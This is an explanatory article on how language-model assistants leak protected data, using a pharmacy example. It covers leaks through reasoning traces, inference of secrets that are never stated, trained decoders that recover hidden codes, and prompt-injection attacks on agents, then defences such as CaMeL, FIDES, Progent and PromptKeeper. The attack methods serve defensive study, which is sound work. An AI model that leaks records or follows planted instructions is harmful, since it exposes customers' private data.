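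Newer open models still do this, to very different degrees. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, between 3 and 49 per cent of replies contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. On Qwen3 (8B), turning on reasoning reduced the share of answers that leaked from 55 to 42 per cent, but 65 per cent of replies leaked something in either the answer or the reasoning. For Olmo 3.1 (32B), the combined figure was 50 per cent, though its answers rarely leaked. Gemma 4 (31B) leaked in only 3 per cent of replies, so the problem isn't inevitable in a reasoning model. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference on any of the models.

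Most of these replies answered questions about someone's data. Otroshi Shahreza also asked questions that had nothing to do with personal data, like the daughter's question about closing time, and Olmo 3 (7B) reproduced protected records in up to 32 per cent of its replies to them. This is a clear case of context echoing, although a customer would see the records only if the product displayed the model's reasoning.

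A company that hides the reasoning should also check whether its software sends that reasoning back to the model with the next message. If so, the copied data stays in the context window even after the company removes the original record. Otroshi Shahreza removed another person's record after the first reply and then asked the model what it had found. In conversations where the record had appeared only in the earlier reasoning, Olmo 3 (7B) repeated part of it in 8 of 57 and Apertus (8B) in 2 of 22. Qwen3, Gemma 4 and the larger Olmo model almost never did.

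## Can a secret leak when the model never states it?

Suppose an assistant is told to keep a digit secret, and a user keeps asking it for a random digit from 0 to 9. The assistant never gives the secret digit and picks evenly among the other nine. Every reply obeys the instruction, but the user eventually sees all nine and can infer that the missing digit is the secret.

If the user has already seen k of the nine digits, the next reply is a new one with probability (9 − k)/9, so he waits 9/(9 − k) replies on average. Adding up the waits gives

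9/9 + 9/8 + … + 9/1 = 9 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9) ≈ 25.5 replies.

He learns a good deal before that. After ten replies, fewer than four digits remain possible on average.

A model's replies reveal nothing about a secret only if their probabilities are the same whatever the secret is. A database error that is identical for every code meets this condition. If a model is asked for a random digit and its secret has no effect on the reply, it gives the secret digit one time in ten, like any other. Avoiding that digit changes the probabilities and so leaks information about the secret, just as repeating it does.

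The method works badly on longer codes if the model avoids only the exact code. By the same formula, finding a four-digit code would take about 98,000 replies, and finding the pharmacy's six-digit discount code would take about 14 million.

Real models also don't pick numbers evenly. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that open models give to each number when asked for a random one. Instruction training made the choices less even in all 15 models that had usable versions from before and after it. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, the trained models almost never gave 1 or 10, and 7 was the most likely choice in 28 of 33 tests. A digit may therefore be missing because the model rarely picks it anyway, and to tell whether the secret is the cause, the user has to know how the same model behaves when it holds other secrets.

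### Stories that give away a word

Holtzman and West, in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (May 2026), gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word. A reader model, normally the same model that wrote the stories, then saw two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

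The reader was correct up to 79 per cent of the time. Some leaks were obvious. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens.

The researchers also tried a stronger instruction to avoid any theme or imagery associated with the word. The last column of the table covers only the first instruction and shows how often the reader named the exact word within 20 guesses, with no options to choose from.

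| Writer | Right story picked, told not to reveal the word | Right story picked, told to avoid its theme | Exact word named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
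| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

With the stronger instruction, the reader did much worse than chance on every model except DeepSeek. The stories had become so unlike their secrets that the reader kept picking the wrong secret. When told to avoid the theme of "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. An observer who knows that the model is avoiding its secret can reverse the reader's answers. GPT-5.4 had seemed to leak least, but its secrets became the easiest to identify this way, with 91 per cent of the reversed answers correct.

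The stronger instruction made the word much harder to guess from scratch. Across all seven models, the reader named it in 2 of 210 trials, compared with 45 under the first instruction. So avoiding a theme helps against someone who has no idea what the secret is, but not against someone trying to confirm a suspicion. If the result extends beyond stories, it matters for the pharmacy's customer, because her relatives may already suspect what she has been prescribed.

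The first instruction did have some effect. Without any instruction, the reader picked the right story 97 to 100 per cent of the time on Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. On Opus, the rate was 78 per cent with or without the instruction.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because each comes from about 420 comparisons that seem to reuse the same 15 stories, one for each secret word. Fifteen stories make 105 pairs, and the researchers used each pair four times. A few unusual stories could shift a result noticeably, so the scores of 44.6 and 41.9 per cent in the first column may not differ meaningfully from chance. The choice of words also affected the scores. With 15 nouns picked at random, the four highest scores fell to between 60 and 70 per cent.

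The effect was already known. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) called it semantic leakage and measured it in 13 models, without asking them to hide anything. *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that an irrelevant fact affects the reply even when the fact is about someone other than the person in the question. In one prompt, for example, Henry likes koalas and the question is about Michael's favourite food.

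Short jokes leaked nothing in Holtzman and West's tests, because the models hardly varied them. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, and a reply that is always the same can't carry information about the secret. Five-paragraph essays leaked secrets only when Llama wrote them. In a story, the secret can influence the model's choice of setting, characters and events, whereas a reply about Saturday opening hours leaves the model very little to choose.

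A model's fixed habit can still give away a secret if the secret is something the model usually writes about. When told to avoid its secret's theme, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, regardless of the secret word. But when the word was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. Someone who read all 15 stories could identify that secret by elimination, as with the missing digit.

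Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion version reached 84 per cent. Gemma 3 went from 59 per cent at 4 billion parameters to over 80 per cent at 12 billion.

### Recovering digits from harmless replies

Holtzman and West's reader had no training for the task, but Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues trained a program to do it in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (August 2026, revised November). They first confirmed that eight commercial models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number. This shows that the models followed the instruction when asked directly, but with only 20 simple requests per model, it doesn't show that they could withstand the extraction methods described earlier.

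The attacker in this study can't see the victim's system prompt, but he can use the same model through its public interface. The attack has three steps:

1. He writes system prompts containing random codes that he has chosen himself, and collects the model's replies to harmless requests, such as requests for random numbers.
2. He trains a decoder, here a small language model, to predict the code from the replies.
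3. He sends similar requests to the victim's assistant and runs the decoder on what comes back.

Decoders recovered every two-digit test code from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit codes, they got the whole code right 82 per cent of the time on Opus and 44 per cent on Gemini. A random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. These are the best results from many combinations of request and decoder, so they are somewhat optimistic.

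The 82 per cent figure for Opus required an adaptive attack that made one request for each digit and based each request on the digits already recovered. Without the adaptive attack, the figure was 44 per cent. On Gemini, the adaptive attack did worse than the simpler one.

Four requests of this kind return roughly 400 numbers, far fewer than the 98,000 needed in the toy calculation, so the models must be doing more than avoiding the exact code. They might also avoid numbers that start with the same digits, which would explain why the first digits were the easiest to recover. With eight-digit codes, the best decoder always got the first digit right on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its average accuracy across all eight digits was at most 41 per cent. The researchers didn't test six-digit codes like the pharmacy's.

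To measure how much the replies reveal, Fairoze and colleagues use channel entropy, the uncertainty about the secret that remains after the decoder has read them:

channel entropy = Σ average of [−log₂ q(correct digit)]

Here q is the probability that the decoder gave to the correct digit. The score is summed over the digit positions and averaged over the test codes. A decoder that learns nothing gives each digit a probability of 1/10, so it scores 3.32 bits per digit, or 6.64 bits for a two-digit code. A decoder that always gives the correct digit a probability of 1 scores zero, so a lower score means more leakage.

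Raising 2 to the power of the channel entropy gives the number of equally likely codes that would leave the attacker just as uncertain. For 6.64 bits, that number is 100. The attacker's best result was 2.06 bits for Opus, or about four codes, and 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or about one and a half. Opus's figure isn't zero, even though decoders could get every test code right, because a decoder can rank the right digit first without being certain of it. A better decoder might find more in the same replies, so the measure shows roughly the least that they reveal.

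The pharmacy's assistant has little reason to produce lists of random numbers, and refusing to do so would block the requests that reveal the most. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing about two-digit codes. But in a separate test with a one-digit secret and 178 prompts from real users, a decoder identified the digit from Opus's replies 61.3 per cent of the time, even after the researchers had deleted every digit from the text. For GPT-5.4, a decoder using only the length of the replies was right 41.3 per cent of the time. Chance was 10 per cent, and the same decoders did no better than that when the researchers trained them on shuffled answers. These rates are approximate because there were only 80 test cases.

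### Why a stronger instruction can leak more

Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of the leakage to suppression, a model's systematic avoidance of a value it was told to protect. They measure it as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

where P(secret) is how often the secret appears among the numbers that the model produces, and P(uniform) is how often it would appear if the model chose evenly. A score of 1 means that the model never produces the secret, as in the toy calculation. A score of 0 means that the secret appears as often as chance predicts.

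Some of the best evidence comes from prompts that contained both protected and unprotected numbers. The decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance on four of the six models tested, but never did better than chance on the unprotected numbers. If the models were influenced by any number they had read, the unprotected numbers should have leaked too.

Models that suppressed more also tended to leak more. The correlation was 0.95, but it comes mostly from the gap between models that leaked and models that didn't. Opus suppressed less than GPT-5.4 (0.63 versus 0.69) but leaked more.

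The researchers then reworded the confidentiality instruction. The terse version was a few words asking the model to keep the secret private. The long version was a formal policy that forbade the model to output, paraphrase or encode the value, or to confirm guesses about it. The table shows the share of digits the decoder got right for two-digit codes, where chance is 0.1.

| Model | Terse instruction | Standard instruction | Long policy |
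|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.054 | 0.433 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.170 | 0.420 | 0.618 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.013 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.241 | 0.231 | 0.296 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.058 |

On Opus, accuracy rose from 0.054 under the terse instruction to 0.643 under the long policy. GPT-5.4 showed a similar rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro suppressed the code almost completely under every wording, and how much it leaked depended little on the wording.

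The decoder was trained only on replies written under the standard instruction. A decoder trained on terse replies might decode them better, so the first column probably overstates how safe terse replies are. But this difference in training can't explain why the decoder did better under the long policy than under the standard instruction. Each figure comes from a single run with ten test codes, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

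This is awkward for developers, because explicit prohibitions reduced direct disclosure in Sahu and colleagues' tests and, in one case, stopped every attack from a web page in Rahman and Kim's. Fairoze and colleagues don't report how the terse instruction performs against direct requests. For the pharmacy, direct requests are the bigger worry, since anyone can make one. Fairoze and colleagues estimate that preparing the adaptive attack on four-digit codes takes 200,000 requests and costs about $5,000 on Opus, which is a lot of money for a staff discount. However, the attacker pays only once per model, because the same decoder works on other assistants that run on it. Changing the code doesn't help, because the decoder can read the new one.

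Suppression may not explain all of the leak. The researchers also tested OLMo 3 (32B), an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. For two-digit codes, a model with no leak would have a channel entropy of 6.64 bits. OLMo's was 2.91 bits before instruction training and 1.37 at the end, so the training made the leak worse, but the earliest version already leaked a lot. That version may have copied the code into its replies instead of avoiding it.

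### Inferring what is in a memory

Most of the pharmacy's private data isn't numeric. To test whether facts about a person can leak, Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 random selections of 15 memories from an invented profile in the *CIMemories* benchmark and had it write routine messages. A decoder then predicted whether a particular memory had been in the context window.

The decoder flagged 63.8 per cent of the memories that were present and about 31.9 per cent of those that weren't. The difference between the two rates, 0.319, is the decoder's advantage over guessing. A language model that looked only for explicit statements had an advantage of 0.058. In one case, the decoder correctly detected from an email about productivity at work that the user had read books about adoption, although the email never mentioned them.

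A single flag from this decoder is weak evidence, because if a given memory is present half the time, a flag is right about two times in three. With a stricter threshold that matched the other judge's false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent, the decoder found 14.0 per cent of the memories that were present, while the judge found 8.2 per cent. The test also covered only one profile, and the attacker could produce training examples from the same set of facts. Someone trying to learn whether a pharmacy customer takes an antidepressant would rarely know the rest of her record well enough to do this.

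In a more active version of the attack, Fairoze and colleagues used planted instructions to obtain full Social Security numbers from agents that had refused direct requests for them.

### When the attack fails

The decoder produces a fixed number of digits, so the attacker must know the secret's length. This is easy to learn at a pharmacy where any employee can tell him that discount codes have six digits, but it may be harder to learn for an unfamiliar password.

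For a secret to leak this way, the prompt must also single it out as something to protect. According to the researchers, a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular value to suppress. But on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the decoder still got 65.6% of the digits right when the prompt only listed the code as an account PIN in a file of personal details and told the model to treat the whole file as confidential. That was almost as many as under the standard instruction. With the same prompt, the decoder's accuracy fell below chance on Opus and GPT-5.4.

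Decoders did no better than chance at recovering codes of four or more digits from two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, although they recovered a single digit 99 per cent of the time from Grok 4.1 Fast and 37 per cent from GPT-5.4 nano. The researchers conclude that more capable models leak more. Their comparison of the eight models is weak evidence for this, because it relates a public ranking to how varied each model's digits are, and the correlation is no longer statistically significant if either of two models is removed. The differences by size within the Llama and Gemma families are better evidence, although they come from stories rather than codes.

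### Two studies of "do not mention X"

If suppression works, telling a model to avoid something makes it appear less often. Psychologists have found that the opposite can happen in people, who may think of a white bear more after being told not to. Two studies named after the white bear experiment looked for this effect in language models, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a rebound. They gave nine open models a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain word, and up to 1,024 tokens of filler. They then measured the probability that the model gave to the forbidden word as the next token, without having it write a reply. Their rebound score compares this with the probability after the longest fillers:

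rebound = log₂ P(word after this filler) − average log₂ P(word after the longest fillers)

A score of 1 means the word is twice as likely as it is after the longest fillers. Most of the models had clearly positive scores soon after the instruction, especially when the filler was about the same topic. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

However, models are often more likely to repeat a word that was mentioned recently, partly because of induction heads. To show that the prohibition caused the rebound, the researchers needed to compare it with a prompt that mentioned the word without forbidding it. Their score compares only short and long fillers.

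In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained probes to detect a concept in the hidden states of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared prompts that asked for the concept, forbade it or left it out. The concept was generally easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, somewhat harder when the prompt forbade it, and much harder when the prompt left it out. On Llama-3.1 (8B), in a version where the prohibition described the concept without naming it, the average scores were 0.77, 0.55 and 0.14 respectively.

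The two findings are compatible because naming a word makes it more available to the model, and forbidding it removes part of that increase. The first study compared the probability of the next word with that after a distant mention, while the second compared hidden states with those after a plain mention.

A probe can also detect information that has no effect on the reply. Ramnauth and Scassellati compared the written text with the forbidden concept and found an average similarity of 0.285 when the prompt prohibited the concept and 0.273 when the prompt never mentioned it. But the similarity was 0.297 when the prompt prohibited something unrelated, so the results don't clearly show that prohibiting a concept draws the text towards it. Holtzman and West likewise did not detect leakage from small Llama models.

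*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 (7B) on 2,500 prompts that each had an expected one-word answer, with and without an instruction not to use that word. The instruction usually made the word less likely, but made it more likely in 13 per cent of the cases where the model obeyed and 27 per cent of those where it didn't. The model used the forbidden word in 44 per cent of replies when it was the obvious answer, and in 5 per cent when it had been unlikely to begin with.

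The pharmacy's code is one of the unlikely words, because an answer about opening hours wouldn't normally include those six digits. Among Rana's prompts of that kind, the prohibition failed on 62 of 1,004, and in those 62 it raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points. Naming the word probably caused many of these failures. The pharmacy could leave the digits out of its instruction, but they would still be elsewhere in the prompt, because the assistant needs them to serve employees.

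## What protects the data if the model cannot be relied on?

The pharmacy put the discount code in its prompt so that the assistant could recognise it. Ordinary software can do this check instead, so the model never needs the stored code.

### Keeping the data out of the context window

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, point out that the only way to keep a system prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model. This is no help with the instructions themselves, since the model has to read them to follow them, but it works well for the discount code:

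1. The employee types the code into a separate field on the page, outside the chat.
2. The software compares it with the stored code and counts failed attempts against the employee's account.
3. If the code matches, the software applies the discount to the order.
4. The model receives the new price and nothing else.

The third step matters as much as the first. If the software only checked the code and left the model to apply the discount, the code would stay secret, but a user without it could still try to persuade the model to apply the discount.

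Counting failed attempts matters because an attacker can still guess the code. Without a limit, finding a six-digit code takes about 500,000 guesses on average, which a program can make. With a limit of five guesses per account, the attacker has a five-in-a-million chance on each account. The pharmacy could also link the discount to the employee's login, which would leave no shared code to steal.

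The customer's record needs a different change. In the original design, the model wrote a phone number into the lookup, so a stranger who knew the customer's number could ask about her order. In the new design, she signs in and the software takes her identity from the login. The model can request "this customer's order" but cannot name another customer. The lookup also returns only the data needed to answer the question, a practice called data minimisation. If she asks whether her order is ready, the model receives only a yes or a no, without her prescriptions.

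| Way for data to get out | Discount code | Customer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Closed | A user can extract only the record of the account he is signed in to |
| Indirect prompt injection | Closed | Open for any part of the record the model has received |
| Context echoing | Closed | Closed for users who aren't signed in, open for anyone using her account |
| Inference | Closed, apart from the permitted guesses | Open wherever someone else can read text written with the record in context |

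Nearly all of the code's column is closed because the code no longer affects the probabilities of the assistant's replies. This depends on the software being correct, and Shen and colleagues found exposed files on OpenAI's platform, which shows that it sometimes isn't.

The customer's record is harder to withhold from the assistant because some questions require it. If the customer's daughter asks about closing time without signing in, the assistant has no record to repeat. If she uses her mother's phone, which is already signed in, the software treats her as her mother. When the customer asks whether a cold remedy is safe with her usual tablets, the assistant needs both her prescriptions and the manufacturer's page, which may contain hostile text.

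### Tracking where data may go

For tasks like that, a company can have software control where the data goes after the assistant has fetched it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other can list who may read the data. When the assistant combines two pieces, only people who may read both may read the result:

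readers(A and B combined) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

Suppose the customer and her pharmacist may read her record, and anyone may read the manufacturer's page. An answer that draws on both is labeled with the permitted readers {customer, pharmacist}. If hostile text on the page causes the model to try to send her record to the manufacturer, the software blocks it because the manufacturer isn't on the list. The software checks only the labels, so an attacker can't get around it by having the data reworded or encoded.

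Anything the model writes after reading the record might depend on it, so the software has to give the record's label even to a reply about closing time. FIDES limits this by keeping some tool results in variables, which the model can pass to other tools by name without reading them. If the model needs a fact from a variable, a second model with no tools reads the contents and answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

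Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted attacks. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies, but attacks succeeded without policy checks. On GPT-4o, it completed 8 per cent more tasks with suitable policies than a basic assistant.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further by fixing the plan before the assistant reads any outside text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Applied to the pharmacy, suppose the customer asks the assistant to email her list of medicines to her doctor, whose address is in his last letter:

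1. A privileged model reads her request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, finds the address, fetches the list and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the address, a quarantined model with no tools reads the letter. The interpreter accepts its answer only if it has the form of an email address.
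4. The interpreter records that the address came from the letter and the list from her record.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the pharmacy's policy, which might allow medical data to go only to addresses of registered doctors. If the address isn't one of them, the software can refuse or ask the customer.

The first three steps resemble the planner and reader that Rahman and Kim tested, an arrangement Willison had proposed in 2023. CaMeL's developers pointed out a gap in it. Someone who tampers with the letter can't change the program, but he can replace the doctor's address with his own, and the program will then send him the list. The last two steps are meant to prevent this.

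Much of the protection comes from those steps. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on a model called MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the share of tasks it completed fell sharply. In two further trials without checks, the user had asked the assistant to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained. So a company that installs the two models without writing good policies gets much less protection than it might expect.

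### What the controls cost

CaMeL is usually reported to complete only modestly fewer tasks than an undefended assistant. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that, with OpenAI's o3 model, it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for the undefended assistant, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67 per cent, but they don't name the model and their reference leads to an unrelated paper.

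AgentDojo probably overstates how well CaMeL works, though. *AgentDyn* (2026) points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan partway through, which a program written in advance can't easily do. The developers of a rival defence hand-picked six open-ended AgentDojo tasks, and CaMeL completed none of them (*DRIFT*, 2025). Ma and colleagues note that CaMeL also completed none of *AgentDyn*'s own tasks, which call for more replanning, with any model tested. Its attack success rate on those tasks was also zero, but that is weak evidence of a good defence because the assistant didn't complete any tasks.

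Some of these failures may come from the set-up. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own tests on these tasks because it needs extensive policies for each group of tools. The privileged model also needs the format of a tool's results in advance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed full descriptions of those results to complete a reasonable share of tasks. These descriptions only have to be written once, and the pharmacy, whose assistant has only a few tools, could write them more easily than a company with hundreds.

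The most recent comparison, *CapLite* (2026), used small models. CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks but used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended assistant. Progent, which checks tool calls against a list of rules, let through 676 attacks but completed more tasks than CaMeL. CapLite's own new design let through none and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, using 17,100 tokens per task. If others confirm this, the computing required will be a weak argument against such controls, but unfinished tasks will remain a drawback.

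Policies can also tire users with repeated requests for permission, and Willison worries that users will start to approve these without reading them. A customer who has confirmed her doctor's address ten times may not notice that the eleventh request shows a different one.

### What flow controls leave open

FIDES and CaMeL both assume that the user can be trusted, and Costa and colleagues also treat the system prompt as public. These assumptions make sense for an office assistant that works for its user, but they mean neither system, as designed, would keep the discount code from a customer who asks for it. For the pharmacy, flow controls can protect the customer's record from hostile pages, but the discount code still has to be removed from the prompt.

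Trusting the user also fails if someone deceives her. Someone might send her text and claim that pasting it in will speed up her order. If she pasted it, the software would treat it as her own request.

Data can also leak through a side channel, an observable effect of the software's behaviour that depends on the secret. Tallam and Miller describe a program that repeats a harmless action a secret number of times. In the pharmacy example, the program might open the manufacturer's site once for each medicine the customer takes. No request contains any private data, but whoever runs the site can count the visits. Fixing the number of visits would close this leak but add some pointless requests. Errors and delays can reveal facts in the same way. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system.

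### An adaptive test from June 2026

Narisetty and colleagues were concerned that researchers had mostly tested these outside controls against fixed attacks, just as they had tested the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. They gave Progent a harder test. Progent's rules specify which tools the assistant may call and with what values, and ordinary software enforces them. But a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task, depending on what the tools return. Narisetty's team targeted that model with planted text that presented the malicious action as a routine step someone had already authorised.

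They used Qwen2.5 (7B) both as the assistant and to write the rules. They combined the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo groups with every planted attack and ran each combination three times. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messages) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
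| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace tasks do not test Progent, because the assistant ignored the planted text in them even with no defence. Without those tasks, Progent still cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth, from 38.7 to 6.4 per cent, and the adaptive attack, at 4.0 per cent, still did no better than the standard one.

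That second result is weaker than it looks. On Slack the adaptive attack did worse than the standard attack, probably because its gentler wording made the assistant less likely to follow it. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single template by hand, whereas Nasr and colleagues refined theirs against each defence. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks with the model's randomness turned down, so they show little more than that the experiment is repeatable. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of the same type, and the study has not been peer-reviewed.

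The adaptive attacks by Ma and colleagues are better evidence, and they seldom got past Progent either. There is also good reason to expect such controls to hold up better than a detector, which fails as soon as the attacker finds wording it doesn't recognise, while a rule about actions limits him to the actions it permits, whatever wording he uses. If the pharmacy's software sends records only to the signed-in customer's registered address, even a model that follows all of the attacker's instructions can only send the customer her own record.

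However, the protection reduced the share of tasks that the assistant completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to the model.

### Checking the reply

Rules about tool calls don't cover what the assistant writes in the chat, so extraction and context echoing can still happen there. A company can have software inspect each reply before the user sees it. The simplest check searches for the protected text. It catches plain copies but misses disguised ones, as the 2023 filter did.

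A filter that compares meanings can also miss leaks. Jiang and colleagues tried one that used an embedding model trained mainly on English, and it could let through a French translation of an English prompt because it didn't detect the similarity. Neither kind of filter can catch a secret that leaks without appearing in the output, as with the missing digit.

PromptKeeper avoids comparing texts. It asks how likely the reply would be if the model had never seen the system prompt. While the model writes a reply of n tokens, the software records the average

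M = (1/n) × Σ log P(token i | system prompt, user's message, earlier tokens)

A reply that draws on the prompt will tend to have a higher M, because the prompt makes its words easier to predict. In advance, the developer collects two sets of replies to real questions, one written with the prompt and one without it, and estimates how M is distributed in each. For a new reply the software then computes

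Λ = (density of M among replies with the prompt) / (density of M among replies without it)

If Λ is above a threshold, the reply appears to depend on the prompt, and the software withholds it. The developer sets the threshold by choosing what share of prompt-dependent replies the software may miss, which was 5 per cent in the main tests. The software should also withhold a translated copy of the prompt, since the prompt makes the translation predictable.

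Refusing to answer after a failed test would itself leak information. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an email-writing assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. They asked it to repeat a sentence stating a word limit, and varied the number. The assistant repeated most of the numbers but returned nothing when the number was close to 100, which revealed the limit. PromptKeeper therefore has the model write a new reply using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only generic instructions. With this change, the assistant repeated the sentence whatever the number was.

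A plain filter for the discount code has the same flaw, even if the model never receives the code. A user could have the assistant print 1,000 six-digit numbers at a time until the software blocks a reply. Finding the right batch would take at most 1,000 replies, and repeatedly halving that batch would reveal the code in about ten more. Once the pharmacy has removed the code from the context window, adding such a filter would make the code less safe.

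Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on 79 prompts from real custom GPTs. They scored how close in meaning the text an attacker obtained was to the true prompt. Even a model with no prompt scores above 70 on this scale.

| Attack and model | No defence | PromptKeeper | Model without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction requests, Llama-3.1 (8B) | 91.0 | 73.1 | 73.2 |
| Ordinary questions, Llama-3.1 (8B) | 90.9 | 85.0 | 83.0 |
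| Ordinary questions, Mistral (7B) | 91.5 | 86.8 | 83.5 |

PromptKeeper did as well against extraction requests as withholding the prompt. In the other attack, a program reconstructs the prompt from replies to ordinary questions, such as what the assistant can help with. PromptKeeper removed about three-quarters of the measurable leakage from this attack on Llama and 59 per cent on Mistral. An instruction not to reveal the prompt had almost no effect on extraction from Llama, with a score of 90.0.

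An assistant can leak a secret without stating it, and even a perfect test of single replies can miss this. For example, an assistant that never gives its secret digit when asked for a random one gives each of the other digits with probability 1/9 instead of 1/10. Each reply is therefore only 1.11 times as likely with the secret as without it. That is too little evidence to justify withholding a reply, but a user can collect as many replies as he likes and see which digit is missing.

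PromptKeeper also suits instructions much better than records. If the customer asks what she has been prescribed, a correct reply should depend on her record, and the test can't distinguish that from an improper disclosure. The developer would have to estimate the two distributions again for every customer. The method also needs the probability of each token, which companies that rent out models often don't provide.

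### Replacing the readable prompt

A developer can also replace the written prompt with learned numbers that have the same effect on the model but are no use to a reader. PromptObfuscation puts these numbers where the prompt's tokens would go, and SysVec adds them inside the model's intermediate layers. In both methods, the developer trains the numbers to reproduce the written prompt's effect on behaviour, then leaves the prompt out, so an attacker who gets the model to repeat its instructions finds no text to copy. *ProxyPrompt* (2025) also substitutes a proxy for the original prompt, and reports protecting 94.70 per cent of prompts, compared with 42.80 per cent for the next best defence. About one prompt in 19 would still be exposed.

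Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of protection on their benchmark, LeakBench, which has 50 system prompts based on real ones, 200 attacks for each model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. Each cell below gives the leakage score (lower is better), then the usefulness score (higher is better), on the same scales as the earlier results for AREA.

| Protection | Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-3.1 (8B) | Mistral (7B) |
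|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt's text (range of four methods) | 5.37–6.08 / 7.11–7.63 | 5.63–7.09 / 7.13–7.59 | 5.25–6.39 / 6.00–7.09 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 3.99 | 5.85 / 5.57 | 2.53 / 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 / 4.34 | 1.12 / 5.34 | Not applicable |
| SysVec | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.95 / 4.13 |

Changing the text of the prompt left the assistant useful, but it still leaked data. Replacing the written prompt stopped nearly all the measured leakage but made the assistant much worse at its job. AREA, which keeps the written prompt, avoided much of that loss of usefulness.

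PromptKeeper's results here are hard to reconcile with those published by its developers, Jiang and colleagues. On Llama-3.1, it leaked about as much as the changes in wording did, whereas Jiang and colleagues found almost no leakage from extraction requests on the same model. The prompts, attacks and scoring all differed. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness to the variety of ordinary replies in their benchmark, which led the test to flag many harmless ones. A more basic reason may be that the test checks whether the prompt influenced a reply, and an effective prompt influences ordinary replies too.

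The scores come from the same small, older models as in the attention study, so they are a poor guide to what a current commercial model would leak. The trade-off may also be milder in larger models, which tend to follow written instructions better.

A more lasting limitation of learned replacements is that they imitate the prompt's effects on a limited set of training examples. When Yang and colleagues tried PromptObfuscation in three working assistants, it preserved the behaviour of the one with a short persona description. The assistant with a long list of rules got substantially worse, and the one that looked things up in documents became unreliable.

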